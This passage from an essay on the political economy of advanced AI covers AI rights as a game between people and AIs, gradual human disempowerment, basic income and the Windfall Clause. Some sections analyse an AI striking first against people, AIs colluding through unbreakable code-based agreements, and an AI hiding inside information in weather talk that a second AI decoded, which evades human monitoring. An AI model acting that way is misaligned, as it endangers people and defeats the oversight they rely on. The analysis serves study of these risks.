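A focal point is enough when nobody gains by departing from it alone. Salib and Goldstein argue that this condition does not hold between people and capable AIs under present law. An AI is its owner's property, so the owner may delete or retrain it at will, and has good reason to if a replacement would be more useful. If the AI resisted, the police and perhaps the army would side with the owner. An AI with goals of its own therefore has a reason to disable people before they disable it, and people who see this have a reason to act quickly.

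The two of them represent this as a game between "humans" and "AIs", with invented payoffs.

| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| **AI leaves people alone** | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

As in any prisoner's dilemma, both sides attack and each get 1,000, when they could have had 3,000 each if neither had attacked. Salib and Goldstein assume that striking first is an advantage and that a war in which both sides attack destroys more than a one-sided attack. They accept that the real situation might resemble a milder game, but they chose this one because it is the hardest to escape. Threatening the AI with fines or punishment doesn't help, since an AI that already expects deletion has nothing more to lose.

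An obvious remedy is to give AIs a right not to be shut down. Suppose the law forbids owners from deleting an AI or changing its goals, but still lets them make it work for them nearly all the time. In Salib and Goldstein's example, an AI that obeys then gets 1,500 and people get 3,500. A war would get the AI only 1,000, so it obeys.

Under this peace, people are safe only while they exploit the AI. If they grew kinder and left it alone, it could get 5,000 by attacking them. The peace would also fail if a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000. The AI would need more than 1,000 or it would fight, and people would need more than 3,000 to prefer this arrangement to leaving the AI alone. With only 3,999 to share, no version of the right could satisfy both.

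The AI would also have little reason to trust that the right will last. Every protection it receives requires people to give something up, so they will be tempted to withdraw it later. If AIs are growing stronger, people may even decide they should withdraw it now, while they still can.

### What repeated trade adds

Salib and Goldstein propose letting AIs own property, make contracts and sue anyone who harms them. Companies already have these three rights, which depend on one another. A contract is worthless to an AI if its owner can confiscate the proceeds, and if people may freely destroy an AI, it is hard for the AI to tell their offers from threats.

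Their historical example is the Portuguese Inquisition, which targeted rich merchants of Jewish descent. It seized all its victims' assets, which paid for finding more victims. Foreign merchants grew reluctant to deal with any Portuguese trader, because they lost their loan if the borrower went to prison. The Inquisition continued even though it damaged the whole country's trade, so it is also an example of people who kept taking when trade would have made their country richer.

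The contracts would be ordinary, such as trading a vaccine design for computing time. A contract not to go to war would be useless, because if either side broke it and won, no court would be left to enforce it. But small trades can be repeated. In the model, each trade is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 trades each side has earned 5,001, slightly more than an attack would bring, and a side that attacked early would give up the gains from later trades.

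This calculation treats a gain in the distant future as equal to a gain today. Salib and Goldstein say that counting later gains for less would simply mean more trades were needed, but that isn't always so. Suppose trade is worth 5 a year to the stronger side, which gives each later year 0.95 of the weight of the year before. All future trade is then worth

5 + 5 × 0.95 + 5 × 0.95² + … = 5 / (1 − 0.95) = 100.

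The strong gain more by taking than by trading only if the prize is worth more than 100, after allowing for losses from fighting and the chance of defeat. If the prize is worth 150, trade won't become the better choice however many more years it continues.

| Gain from trade each year | Weight of each year relative to the one before | Value of all future trade |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.95 | 100 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 20 |
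| 5 | 0.80 | 25 |
| 5 for ten years, then nothing | 0.95 | About 40 |

In the second row, the weaker side's contribution has fallen to 1, and a prize of 21 is enough to make taking worthwhile, even though neither side has become greedier or better armed. The third row describes an impatient trader. An AI that wants to finish something this year has little reason to value trade ten years from now, which is another reason to care about what AI systems want.

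The last row is perhaps the most worrying. The weaker side still contributes as much as ever, but less than half of the original protection is left because the stronger side can see that these contributions will end. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge in a footnote that cooperation emerges in their model only if the game has no fixed last round.

If future trade is valuable enough, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to trade if the other will and attacks only if it expects an attack. A focal point can help, because neither side gains by attacking if the other stays peaceful. Salib and Goldstein suggest that the law could provide one. They would grant the rights early, while AIs are still weak enough to exploit, because giving up that advantage would show that people meant to trade.

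This proposal would not require giving AIs the vote, so a legislature could presumably tax away everything they earned. Salib and Goldstein reply that foreign companies can't vote either, and governments rarely tax away all their earnings because that would end the trade. That seems right, but it means the AIs' safety would depend on their being useful to people. If AIs became the stronger side, people's safety would depend on their being useful to AIs.

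Some evidence suggests that trade keeps the peace among humans. Salib and Goldstein cite a finding that Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims historically traded with each other have less religious violence today. They also cite an experiment in which Israelis who got the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. In a 1999 review of research on trade and conflict, about twice as many studies linked trade with peace as linked it with conflict. But Britain and Germany were major trading partners when they went to war in 1914. These cases also involve groups that could hurt each other badly, so they are weak evidence of what a far stronger party would do.

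If an AI could destroy humanity while losing almost nothing itself, Salib and Goldstein write, "We are dead either way," whether or not AIs have rights. Rights make a difference only for AIs that are too strong to control but too weak to be sure of winning a conflict. Even if such an AI kept the peace, it could use its earnings to grow until it no longer needed to trade.

To prevent this, they would forbid AIs to buy weapons and political influence or to improve themselves without human oversight. Such rules could have some force, since an AI with property has something to lose. They also suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if AIs attacked. That might work, but people would then be relying on a threat, much as nuclear powers do, rather than on the gains from trade.

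Peace can also come on terms that are very bad for the weaker side. In one of Salib and Goldstein's illustrations, a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side would have an even chance of winning. Each could expect 40% from fighting, so both would prefer any peaceful division that gave them more than that. If the AI instead had a 90% chance of winning and the war would destroy only 5%, the AI could expect 85.5% from fighting and people 9.5%. Both could still do better through peace, but people could get at most 14.5%.

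### A trading company that took Bengal

In Salib and Goldstein's model, an attack ends the trade, but the East India Company's history suggests that a strong trader may be able to take by force and keep buying. For about a century, the London company bought cotton and silk cloth in Bengal, mostly with silver. In 1756 Siraj ud-Daulah, the ruler of Bengal, captured its settlement at Calcutta, partly because the Company had been strengthening its fortifications without his permission. The Company said it was preparing for a French attack. Each side had some reason to see the other's precautions as a threat, as in Schelling's story of the burglar.

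In 1757 the Company's commander, Robert Clive, secretly agreed with Mir Jafar, one of Siraj ud-Daulah's generals, to put Mir Jafar on Siraj's throne. Powerful Bengali bankers backed the plot, and Clive defeated Siraj's much larger army at Plassey. In 1765, after another victory, the Company obtained the right to collect Bengal's taxes, from which Clive expected a profit of about £1.65 million a year.

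The Company went on buying cloth, but now it paid largely with money it had taken from Bengalis. William Bolts, a former employee with a grudge against it, wrote in 1772 that its agents forced weavers to accept prices at least 15% below the market rate. Warren Hastings, the Company's governor, estimated that the famine of 1769 and 1770 killed at least a third of Bengal's people, though some historians think this figure is too high. He also reported that the Company collected more land tax in 1771 than in 1768.

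The Company gained a yearly income, which changes the earlier arithmetic. Suppose conquest costs 30 and then yields 8 a year, compared with 5 from trade. To someone who gives each year 0.95 of the weight of the year before, the additional 3 a year is worth 60, so conquest is profitable. At a weight of 0.80, it is worth only 15, and conquest loses money. So although patience makes people less willing to give up trade for a single prize, it can make them more willing to fight for a permanent income.

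Conquest did not clearly benefit the Company's shareholders. By 1772 it was close to bankruptcy and had to ask the British government for a loan. But after Plassey, Clive had received £234,000 from Mir Jafar, an enormous fortune at the time. The people who chose to fight would not bear most of the cost, so calculating what was best for the Company would have been a poor way to predict what it did.

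India also had many centres of power in 1757, including the French, the Marathas and several regional rulers. They did not unite against the Company, which won partly by making deals with some neighbours against others. Mir Jafar and the bankers entered those deals willingly. A multipolar world can end this way if the strongest actor offers each possible opponent a good enough deal.

The East India Company needed living weavers and taxpayers, but this gave Bengalis little protection during the famine of 1770. An AI that needed nothing from people would not have even that reason for restraint.

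### Losing influence without a seizure

The Company seized power openly, in battle. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could also lose their influence gradually, without anyone attacking them. It observes that governments, economies and cultures serve people tolerably well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. These institutions also need people to keep them running, which may matter more but is easy to overlook because it has always been true.

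A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Rulers who wanted productive workers and willing soldiers had a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police who will obey, and police can refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their relatives. Workers have similar influence over the economy. For more than a century, about 60% of America's national income has gone to workers, who spend much of it on what they want.

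Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could remove these needs one by one. Suppose a government gets 60% of its revenue from taxing wages. If neglecting its schools cuts wages by a tenth, it loses 6% of its revenue. If taxes on AI companies' profits later supply 95% of revenue and taxes on wages only 5%, the same neglect loses it 0.5%. The government then has much less financial reason to maintain its schools, even though nobody has repealed any rights.

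This process can happen without machines or people plotting it. A company that insists on human managers may lose business to one that doesn't, and a country that insists on human soldiers may fall behind its rivals. Attempts to fix one institution can also weaken people's influence over another. If the government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people can still buy food, but the government they now rely on no longer needs them.

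Nearly all of these steps could be voluntary. The company buys a better service, the customer pays a lower price, and the government hires a more reliable clerk. Yet together these steps could leave people unable to resist if someone decided to take what they own. Premise 5 would then fail because of the kind of voluntary dealing it was meant to protect.

The best real-world evidence comes from states that depend on oil revenue. Kulveit and colleagues note that their governments tend to be less answerable to citizens, whose taxes they don't need. Norway remained a democracy after it found oil, but it had been one for decades beforehand. Losing influence doesn't always make people poor. Qatar's government gives its citizens free health care and well-paid jobs but very little say over who rules. This resembles what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, in which people live comfortably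 but decide less and less. They worry that it could become absolute, with people priced out of necessities, as in Barnett's argument.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that this account leaves out how people would react. Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that strengthens the drift but none that slows it, and the public in their scenarios is mostly passive. Jedlička thinks history suggests such passivity is unlikely. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to limit the use of AI. Jedlička also expects AI to spread at different speeds in America, Europe and China because their institutions differ, so a loss of influence in one place need not become global.

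Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for an upheaval that people start because they expect transformative AI, possibly before it arrives. People would be acting on a belief that might be wrong, as they would in the first strike that Duettmann, Miller and Peterson fear.

This is a good objection to treating the drift as inevitable, but it is less reassuring about how the conflict would end. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers, and a revolt often succeeds when soldiers change sides, so resistance may be weakest once AI has replaced workers and soldiers. Jedlička accepts that a failed uprising could entrench the existing order, and that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before any unrest. To resist effectively, people will probably have to start while companies and governments still need them.

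### Machines that can bind themselves

*Gaming the Future* also warns that AI systems might cooperate with one another better than people can. People can't read each other's minds, so relying on a promise always carries some risk, but programs could show each other their code. Duettmann, Miller and Peterson cite research by Andrew Critch and colleagues suggesting that this could let programs cooperate where we would normally expect them not to.

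A simple program can cooperate safely in a prisoner's dilemma by reading its opponent's code. It cooperates if that code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two copies of it get 3 points each in a single game, while two strangers who defect out of caution get 1 each. Neither copy can cheat the other, because a program written to cheat would have different code.

Cooperation through unbreakable agreements is good for those taking part and possibly terrible for everyone else. Suppose people have a strength of 40 and six AIs have 10 each. If the AIs distrust one another, nobody can overpower the rest. If they can make an agreement that none of them can break, they become a single actor with a strength of 60, and the world is no longer multipolar even though no individual AI has grown stronger.

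People might not notice such an agreement. De Witt and colleagues gave an AI bad inside news about Microsoft, told it to keep the news secret, and allowed it to talk about the weather. When someone asked for investment advice, it mentioned clouds on the horizon. A human reader could learn little from this, but a second AI worked out the warning. The book relies on monitoring by many parties to restrain powerful actors, and this monitoring is much less useful if the monitors can pass each other messages that people can't read.

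Binding commitments could also help an AI get more out of people without using force. In the ultimatum game, Bob did better by sometimes refusing a nine-to-one split, because his partners then offered him more. Suppose an AI can prove that its code will never offer him more than one token. Refusing can no longer raise the offer, so he must choose between one token and nothing. He may accept, and by some philosophers' definitions of consent, he does so voluntarily.

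People could respond by using AI agents of their own. Duettmann, Miller and Peterson imagine Alice and Bob each publishing an agent's code. Alice's agent hands over her share of a project if Bob's share arrives by Friday, and Bob's agent does the same for her. Both can check the code before they start, so neither has to trust the other. People could then make commitments as firm as a machine's. But an agent that can't break a promise also can't correct a mistake in its instructions, so Alice would have to know what she wanted before the bargaining began.

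## Public rules and institutions that would be needed

Even if Alice and Bob use agents that can't break a promise, their contract relies on rules that neither wrote, such as those that determined who owned what when the bargaining began. Where one of the premises fails, other rules have to make up for it. People who choose badly need loyal and capable advice, and outsiders need a way to make others pay for harming them. People with little to sell need an income that doesn't depend on selling anything, which would also make them freer to refuse bad offers. Most of these safeguards use compulsion (taxes, bans and duties that courts enforce), so a defender of voluntary cooperation has to explain why they don't defeat its purpose.

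### Agents that owe their users a duty

Human agents such as lawyers and brokers have legal duties to their clients. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) proposes using this body of law as a framework for AI agents, which would then owe their users loyalty, care and obedience. Suppose Erin's agent books a hotel when she would have preferred a cottage. The booking was disloyal if the hotel paid the agent's developer a commission, careless if the developer never checked whether the agent understood its customers, and disobedient if the agent spent 600 when Erin had set a limit of 500. An AI has no money to pay damages, so these duties would have to bind the company behind it.

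Erin may never learn that the cottage existed, so she can't easily sue. A regulator could do better by testing the agent on thousands of invented customers with known tastes and checking whether commissions change its bookings. Flattery would be harder to police, because customers rate flattering answers highly and a company could say it was giving them what they wanted.

A loyal agent is also useless if shops refuse to deal with it. Amazon and other large platforms forbid automated access in their terms of service, and Pattison and colleagues report that a federal court hearing Amazon's case against the AI company Perplexity seems to be moving toward requiring agents to have the platform's permission as well as the user's. They propose that anyone entitled to use a service should normally be able to send an agent instead. Platforms would have to disclose what they block, and agents would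 have to identify themselves. A platform could still restrict agents to prevent fraud or overload, but not to protect its own agent from competition. *The Coasean Singularity?* also predicts that outcomes will depend on whether agents work within one platform or across many.

American competition law is little help here because the Supreme Court held in 2004 that companies generally have no duty to aid their competitors. Pattison and colleagues therefore look mainly to consumer protection law and new legislation. In June 2026, Senator Mark Warner released a draft bill on agents' access to platforms.

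Disclosure can hurt buyers, since a seller who knows whom an agent represents may raise the price. Cryptography can reduce this problem through zero-knowledge proofs, which let an agent show that it can afford a purchase without revealing its budget. But hiding budgets from sellers wouldn't have helped the buyers in Zhu and colleagues' experiment, because their own agents accepted higher prices when given larger budgets.

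### A capable agent for everyone

Even a perfectly loyal agent can lose to a better one. Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Inequality*, distinguish whether people can get an agent, how good it is, and how many they can run. Differences in number have no close parallel in earlier gaps in access to technology. A company with 1,000 agents can pursue 1,000 customers at once, while someone with a better phone can still make only one call at a time. Each extra agent adds less, though, if they are all alike.

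Seb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* in a personal capacity, suggests that governments or charities could provide basic agents to people who can't afford them, much as public defenders represent poor defendants. Alternatively, they could give everyone vouchers or an allowance of computing power. Krier expects this to be cheap because the price of a given level of AI ability keeps falling.

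The comparison with public defenders is less encouraging than Krier intends. American public defenders often have far more cases than they can handle, while rich defendants can hire the lawyers they want. A fixed level of ability gets cheaper over time, but bargaining results depend on ability relative to the other side. In Anthropic's market, people with the weaker model would have lost about $51 over twenty trades, even though that model would have seemed impressive a few years earlier. A public agent would have to improve as fast as the agents it bargains against. It may be more realistic to guarantee a good agent for dealings where a mistake is very costly, such as a lease or a medical bill.

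Sharp and colleagues discuss a stronger guarantee, universal basic agency, which treats a good agent as what the philosopher John Rawls called a primary good, something useful for almost any plan of life. They leave open whether the state should supply the agent or subsidise private ones. A single state supplier could lock everyone into one system, and people might hesitate to use a government's agent to contest that government's decisions. Subsidies avoid this problem, but people would then choose among private agents with all the weaknesses they show when choosing advisers.

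### Charging for harm to outsiders

Under a liability rule, the quarry would pay for the damage its dust does, so its owner would have a reason to control the dust without a regulator telling him how. This works if victims can identify who harmed them and the culprit can pay. Suppose a company worth 100 runs a 10% risk of causing damage of 1,000, and a precaution costing 20 would remove the risk. The precaution is worthwhile, because the expected damage is 100. But the company can't pay more than it is worth, so it expects to pay only 10 and skips the precaution. Compulsory insurance would help, since the insurer would charge careless companies more.

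It may also be unclear whom to sue when AI agents cause harm. If twenty agents from different companies cause a market crash together, each company can say that its agent did nothing unusual. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) suggest treating such a group as one accountable party, much as the law treats a corporation. Someone would still have to decide which companies share the cost of any damages.

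Nobody could have traced a particular child's lead exposure to a particular tank of petrol. A charge on each unit of pollution makes such tracing unnecessary, though it requires an estimate of the average damage. A tax on AI capacity is cruder, and Pinter's model suggests that it would do harm in some industries.

Krier hopes agents could replace many of these rules with Coase's kind of bargaining, since they could contact a whole village and negotiate for a fraction of a cent. To stop one resident from demanding a fortune, each resident would privately enter the lowest payment they would accept, and software would combine these into a single offer. Krier argues that residents wouldn't gain by lying, because everyone would receive the same price and an inflated demand might prevent the deal.

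This solves less than it seems to. Suppose a sale is worth 200 to the quarry and its customer. The dust costs 999 villagers 0.15 each and a villager with asthma 5, for a total of 154.85, so the sale could compensate everyone. But if every villager is paid the same price, it has to be 5 to satisfy the one with asthma, for a total of 5,000. If each villager instead receives the amount they named, each has a reason to ask for more, and the deal fails if 46 of them add 1 to their demands. The economists George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite proved in 1990 that under fairly general conditions, the chance of a worthwhile deal going through falls toward zero as more people get a veto. Faster agents don't remove this problem, because it comes from private information rather than slow communication. Krier would also tax people on the prices they claim and make those who block a project pay for the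 benefits others lose. These measures might work, but both are compulsory.

The villagers' club also resembles a cartel, since it sets one price for clean air. Competition law has to distinguish such clubs and trade unions from the vending machine agents that agreed to keep drinks above $2.15. American law already bans price-fixing agreements and exempts unions. The agents' written messages would be good evidence in court if companies were legally responsible for what their agents agreed to. Some pricing programs have learned in simulations to keep prices high without exchanging messages. These are harder to act against because there is no agreement to prosecute. A regulator might then have to limit how many rivals use the same pricing system.

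Some harms are too large to compensate with money, such as those caused when an agent helps someone release a deadly pathogen. Krier accepts that the state has to forbid such acts outright.

### Income that doesn't come from work

Suppose an economy of 100 people produces 100 units a year. Ninety workers own nothing and earn 60 between them, and ten owners receive the other 40 as income from capital. AI then raises output to 300, but labour's share falls from 60% to 20%, so total wages stay at 60 while capital income rises from 40 to 240. A 25% levy on capital income raises 60, which the government divides equally among all 100 people.

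| | Before AI | After AI, no levy | After AI, 25% levy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total wages | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Capital income after the levy | 40 | 240 | 180 |
| Income shared by everyone | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Average worker's income | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.27 |
| Average owner's income | 4 | 24 | 18.6 |

Both groups do much better under the levy than they did before AI, but each owner ends up with 5.4 less than they would with AI and no levy. The levy therefore looks like a seizure if owners were already entitled to the full 24, and otherwise like a way of sharing gains.

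A worker who lost their job would do worse than the average, receiving only 0.6, slightly less than the 0.67 they used to earn. Making up the difference would take a levy of about 28%. The result also depends on growth. If labour's share fell to 20% while output stayed at 100, the same levy would raise only 20, and the average worker's income would fall from 0.67 to 0.42.

Several heads of AI companies favour something like this. Knight (2026), in *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders*, quotes Anthropic's Dario Amodei suggesting a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, if AI permanently lowers the demand for labour. Taxes on the relevant companies or on capital gains could pay for it. Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing* proposes extending these taxes to AIs if they come to own property.

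Critics of universal basic income used to object mainly that people would stop working. *Universal Basic Income Is Coming. AI Forced the Conversation* (Mureithi, 2026) cites payments in Alaska and in Stockton, California, as evidence against this. However, a larger American experiment by Eva Vivalt and colleagues found that people who received $1,000 a month for three years worked slightly less, by between one and two hours a week. The objection matters much less if machines do nearly all the work.

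Cost is a bigger obstacle, especially in poor countries. Mint's *Safety net cue* calculates that paying 1,000 rupees a month (about $12) to every Indian adult who earns too little to pay income tax would cost more than 11 trillion rupees a year. That is about a fifth of the central government's budget, and nobody could live on the payment. Mureithi adds that countries such as Kenya, India and the Philippines have many workers in customer service and data processing, which AI can increasingly do. If the profits go to American companies, India can't easily tax them.

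Payments can also leave people dependent on whoever makes them. The American congressman Greg Casar, in Common Dreams' *'We Don't Have to Let It Happen'* (2026), objects that technology companies want a small basic income to make mass unemployment tolerable. Owning shares might give people a stronger position, since governments usually find it easier to cut a benefit than to confiscate property. But people can sell their shares. In the early 1990s, Russia gave every citizen a voucher for shares in state companies, and many sold theirs for very little. Mint suggests giving Indians small portfolios of shares, with some restriction on selling them.

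A public fund can hold the shares instead. *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita* (Hill and Menke) describes a proposal by OpenAI's Sam Altman for the largest AI companies to give the American government 5% of their shares, worth about $800 billion. Senator Bernie Sanders wants 50%, which *Silicon Valley Socialism* (Cameron, 2026) values at $7 trillion. If such a fund kept its shares and paid out 4% of their value each year, each American would get about $94 under Altman's proposal and about $820 under Sanders's. Norway's oil fund pays for a good deal of public spending because it holds $2.2 trillion for fewer than 6 million people and the government doesn't use up the capital.

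If a government owns half of an AI company, a strict safety rule that cuts the company's value by $100 billion costs the public fund $50 billion. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that AI companies may want the government as a shareholder partly as insurance against regulation. Public ownership, meant to protect people with little to sell, could therefore weaken the regulation that protects outsiders. A tax on unusually high profits creates a similar conflict of interest, but a government can change a tax rate without having to find a buyer for its shares. Progress' *We squandered the North Sea oil windfall* recommends taxing monopoly profits rather than productive investment, which would also discourage companies less from building things.

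### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes that companies sign a binding contract to donate part of any profits that are very large relative to the world economy. They would sign before anyone knows which of them will become extremely rich. The paper's illustrative rates work like tax brackets.

| Part of the company's profits, as a share of world output | Share donated |
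|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

A company with profits equal to 2% of world output would donate 1% of the 0.9 percentage points in the second bracket and 20% of the 1 percentage point in the third, for a total of 0.209% of world output, or about a tenth of the company's profits. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a company earning $5 trillion in 2060, which would donate $488 billion, or about $49 for each of roughly 10 billion people. The money could do a great deal for the poorest billion, but it couldn't replace anyone's wages.

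The clause might also never apply. O'Keefe and colleagues found no company in history that had reached the 20% bracket. The amount donated also depends on how concentrated the industry is. One company with profits of 9% of world output would donate about 18% of them, while ten companies with profits of 0.9% each would donate less than 1% of the same total. A tax on all capital income doesn't have this gap, but governments usually spend taxes on their own citizens, while the clause could pay people anywhere.

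### The second welfare theorem

A two-person economy illustrates the second welfare theorem. Suppose Alice starts with ten loaves and ten cheeses and Bob starts with nothing. Each loaf or cheese costs 1, and both people like to eat equal amounts of the two. If the government transfers 10 in purchasing power from Alice to Bob, each ends up with five loaves and five cheeses without any official deciding who eats what.

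More generally, let p be the prices, ωᵢ what person i starts with, and Tᵢ the transfer they receive, which is negative for those who pay. Each person can buy any bundle xᵢ that satisfies

p·xᵢ ≤ p·ωᵢ + Tᵢ, where the transfers add up to zero.

According to the second welfare theorem, under certain conditions any efficient outcome can be reached through prices and transfers that lead everyone to choose their part in it freely. In Bengal, the theorem would have supported giving labourers money over capping the price of rice, because a cap gives traders less reason to bring in more rice.

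The theorem's conditions are hard to meet even without AI. The transfers must not depend on anything people can change, such as their earnings, because taxing earnings gives people a reason to earn less. Production also must not have large economies of scale. If a model costs $1 billion to train and one cent to answer a question, a competitive price of one cent would never cover the cost of training. Governments can therefore only approximate what the theorem describes.

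Perrier, whose work on delegation extended the first theorem, argues in a companion paper that advanced AI adds further conditions. Prices alone can't secure everyone's wellbeing if people need rights that money can't replace. Suppose Erin has a right to decide for herself what to believe. If the government let companies manipulate her and paid her compensation, her life would not be as good as if her right had been respected, so the government has to protect the right directly.

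A transfer can also fail if the recipient's preferences change before she spends it. Suppose the government works out on Monday that Erin needs 10 to buy food and heating, and pays her. On Wednesday an AI persuades her to want something else, and on Friday she spends the 10 on that. The transfer was correct for her preferences on Monday, but the outcome is no longer the one the government chose. Perrier counts this as a failure only when the change comes from manipulation, not ordinary learning.

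The theorem also assumes that everyone knows who the people are. If AIs qualified for an equal payment, one that copied itself 1,000 times could collect 1,000 payments. Perrier requires settled rules about whose welfare counts, copying, and self-modification. If an AI's choices vary with context, there must also be a stable way to tell which of its preferences count. Finally, officials must be able to tell real compliance from imitation, which is difficult if the AIs are more capable than the institutions checking them.

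Perrier proves that the standard argument needs these conditions, but doesn't prove that redistribution fails without them. Pensions and food aid have helped people in economies that never met the classical conditions. Still, the paper undermines the idea that a government could pay everyone a basic income and then safely ignore what AI systems do in the market.

### Markets built for agents

Tomašev and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, propose designing some of the markets where agents trade instead of letting them develop by accident. They worry about a repeat of 2010, when trading programs contributed to a sudden stock market crash. If agents traded in a partly separate market with its own currency, a crash there might do less damage elsewhere.

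A separate currency could also give people equal bargaining power. Tomašev and colleagues borrow an idea from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who imagined people dividing resources in an auction where everyone starts with the same amount of money. Suppose Erin and Dave each have 100 tokens, and their agents bid for a cottage and a flat. Erin would pay up to 70 tokens to have the cottage instead of the flat, and Dave would pay up to 50. If the cottage costs 60 and the flat is free, Erin takes the cottage and keeps 40 tokens, while Dave takes the flat and keeps 100. Neither would swap their home and remaining tokens for the other's, so the result passes Dworkin's "envy test". If they bid in dollars and Dave were richer, he could take both homes.

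The design works only if the tokens stay equal. If people can sell them for dollars, those who need money will sell and the rich will end up with most of them. Banning sales would make the tokens worth less to someone who needs food more than a holiday. Better agents may also bid more cleverly, as Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge, and people without agents would miss out.

Someone who invents 100 false identities could collect 10,000 tokens. To prevent this, the market could require proof that each account belongs to a different living person. One company scans people's irises, and another system relies on people vouching for those they know. Sellers could carry digital certificates of past honest sales, which buyers could check without trusting the seller. Tomašev and colleagues also suggest paying agents for progress toward public goals, such as cutting a university's energy use. Agents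 might then find ways to lower the measured energy use without saving any energy.

AI overseers would watch these markets and freeze suspicious transactions, and people would review only the hardest cases. This seems unavoidable if agents trade faster than people can read. But in a market with a million transactions a day, an overseer that wrongly flags one in 1,000 would freeze 1,000 honest transactions every day. Overseers that run on the same model as the traders may also share their blind spots. Tomašev and colleagues recommend small trials first, such as managing deliveries in one city.

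### Rules that people never agreed to

Nozick would object to most of these measures because they force people to pay for purposes they didn't choose. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, he argued that a state could arise without violating anyone's rights. People without a government would hire protection agencies, and one agency would probably come to dominate each area. It could stop people who hadn't hired an agency from enforcing their own rights in risky ways, but it would have to compensate them, which it could do by protecting them too. The result would be a minimal state that protects everyone against force, theft and fraud and enforces contracts. Nozick held that any more extensive state violates rights.

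Even this state compels people, since the independents never agreed to give up enforcing their own rights. Nozick's theory also allows more redistribution than its reputation suggests. He accepted a version of Locke's condition that people may not claim unowned things if this leaves others worse off. If every water hole in a desert dries up except one, its owner may not charge whatever he likes. A similar limit would seem to apply if the owners of AI bought nearly all the land that could grow food. Nozick also allowed that making up for past injustices might temporarily require a more extensive state.

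Rawls gave a more general reason for compulsory rules in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and later essays. Even if each deal is fair on its own, the results accumulate until some people have so much more wealth and opportunity than others that later deals are no longer fair. Nobody can prevent this by dealing honestly, because it results from millions of other transactions. Rawls therefore wanted institutions to maintain what he called background justice, for example through inheritance taxes and public education. People could then pursue their own interests within the rules. On this view, a levy helps keep agreements meaningfully voluntary.

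To choose the rules, Rawls asked what people would agree to if they didn't know their own talents, wealth or place in society. He thought they would accept inequalities only if these benefited the worst-off group. In the example of the levy, this would mean raising the rate on owners only as long as doing so helped that group. If a 75% levy discouraged so much investment that capital income fell from 240 to 60, it would raise only 45, less than the 25% levy does.

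But Rawls was describing a single society whose members all contribute to it over a full life. He set aside people too disabled to work and supported only limited duties to foreigners. A claim about all humanity requires extending his argument to the whole world, as others have done. They can't also claim, as Rawls did, that the rules divide the benefits of a cooperative scheme to which everyone contributes.

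The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock stayed closer to voluntarism. In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), they argued that people could all agree in advance to rules that would sometimes bind them against their will. A group that can make decisions easily will more often impose costs on members who object. Requiring more members to agree makes bargaining take longer and lets each member demand more for a vote. The following invented numbers illustrate the costs each member might expect.

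| Share of members who must agree | Cost of unwelcome decisions | Cost of reaching decisions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One member is enough | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 51% | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| 75% | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| Everyone | 0 | 90 | 90 |

Every member does best when 75% must agree, so all of them could voluntarily give up their veto. The villagers might accept a dust tax this way, even though some will later vote against its rate. Buchanan and Tullock thought people unsure of their future incomes might also agree to some redistribution as insurance.

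This argument reconciles compulsion with consent better than the others do, but it works best while people don't know who will win and lose. Someone who already owns a large part of an AI company has little reason to insure against poverty. O'Keefe and colleagues make the same point about the Windfall Clause, which becomes more expensive to sign as a company's chance of enormous profits rises. Nobody alive has signed such a constitution either. The argument shows only that reasonable people could have agreed to certain rules, which is weaker than consent. It still rules out many arrangements, such as a tax that only one minority pays.

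### When governments fail

Buchanan and Tullock also warned that voters and officials pursue their own interests, just as shoppers and managers do. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation for their own benefit. For example, 79 companies applied to the US federal aviation board between 1950 and 1974 to start scheduled domestic services, and it approved none of them. Each passenger lost only a little through higher fares, but the existing airlines gained a lot, which gave them a strong reason to lobby. A law against dealing with unregistered AI agents, which Tomašev and colleagues mention as an option, could protect the largest AI companies in the same way.

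Governments also can't easily bind themselves. If a company breaks a contract, a court can make it pay, but no higher authority can force a government to keep its promise of a basic income. Krier hopes AI will make corruption easier to detect by automatically auditing public spending. This should help where voters or courts can punish the corruption it finds, but it would do much less in a state that no longer needs its citizens' work or taxes.

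This suggests choosing simple rules that are hard to bend in favour of particular companies. Equal payments to everyone and a uniform charge on pollution give officials fewer favours to sell than special grants and individual permits do. But none of this implies that markets do better without government. Removing the limit on leaded petrol would not have protected children from the companies that sold it.

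### Communities that govern themselves

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied people who managed shared resources without selling them off or handing them to a government. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she described the Swiss village of Törbel, where a rule from 1517 forbade villagers to send more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed over the winter. A local official fined violators and kept half of each fine.

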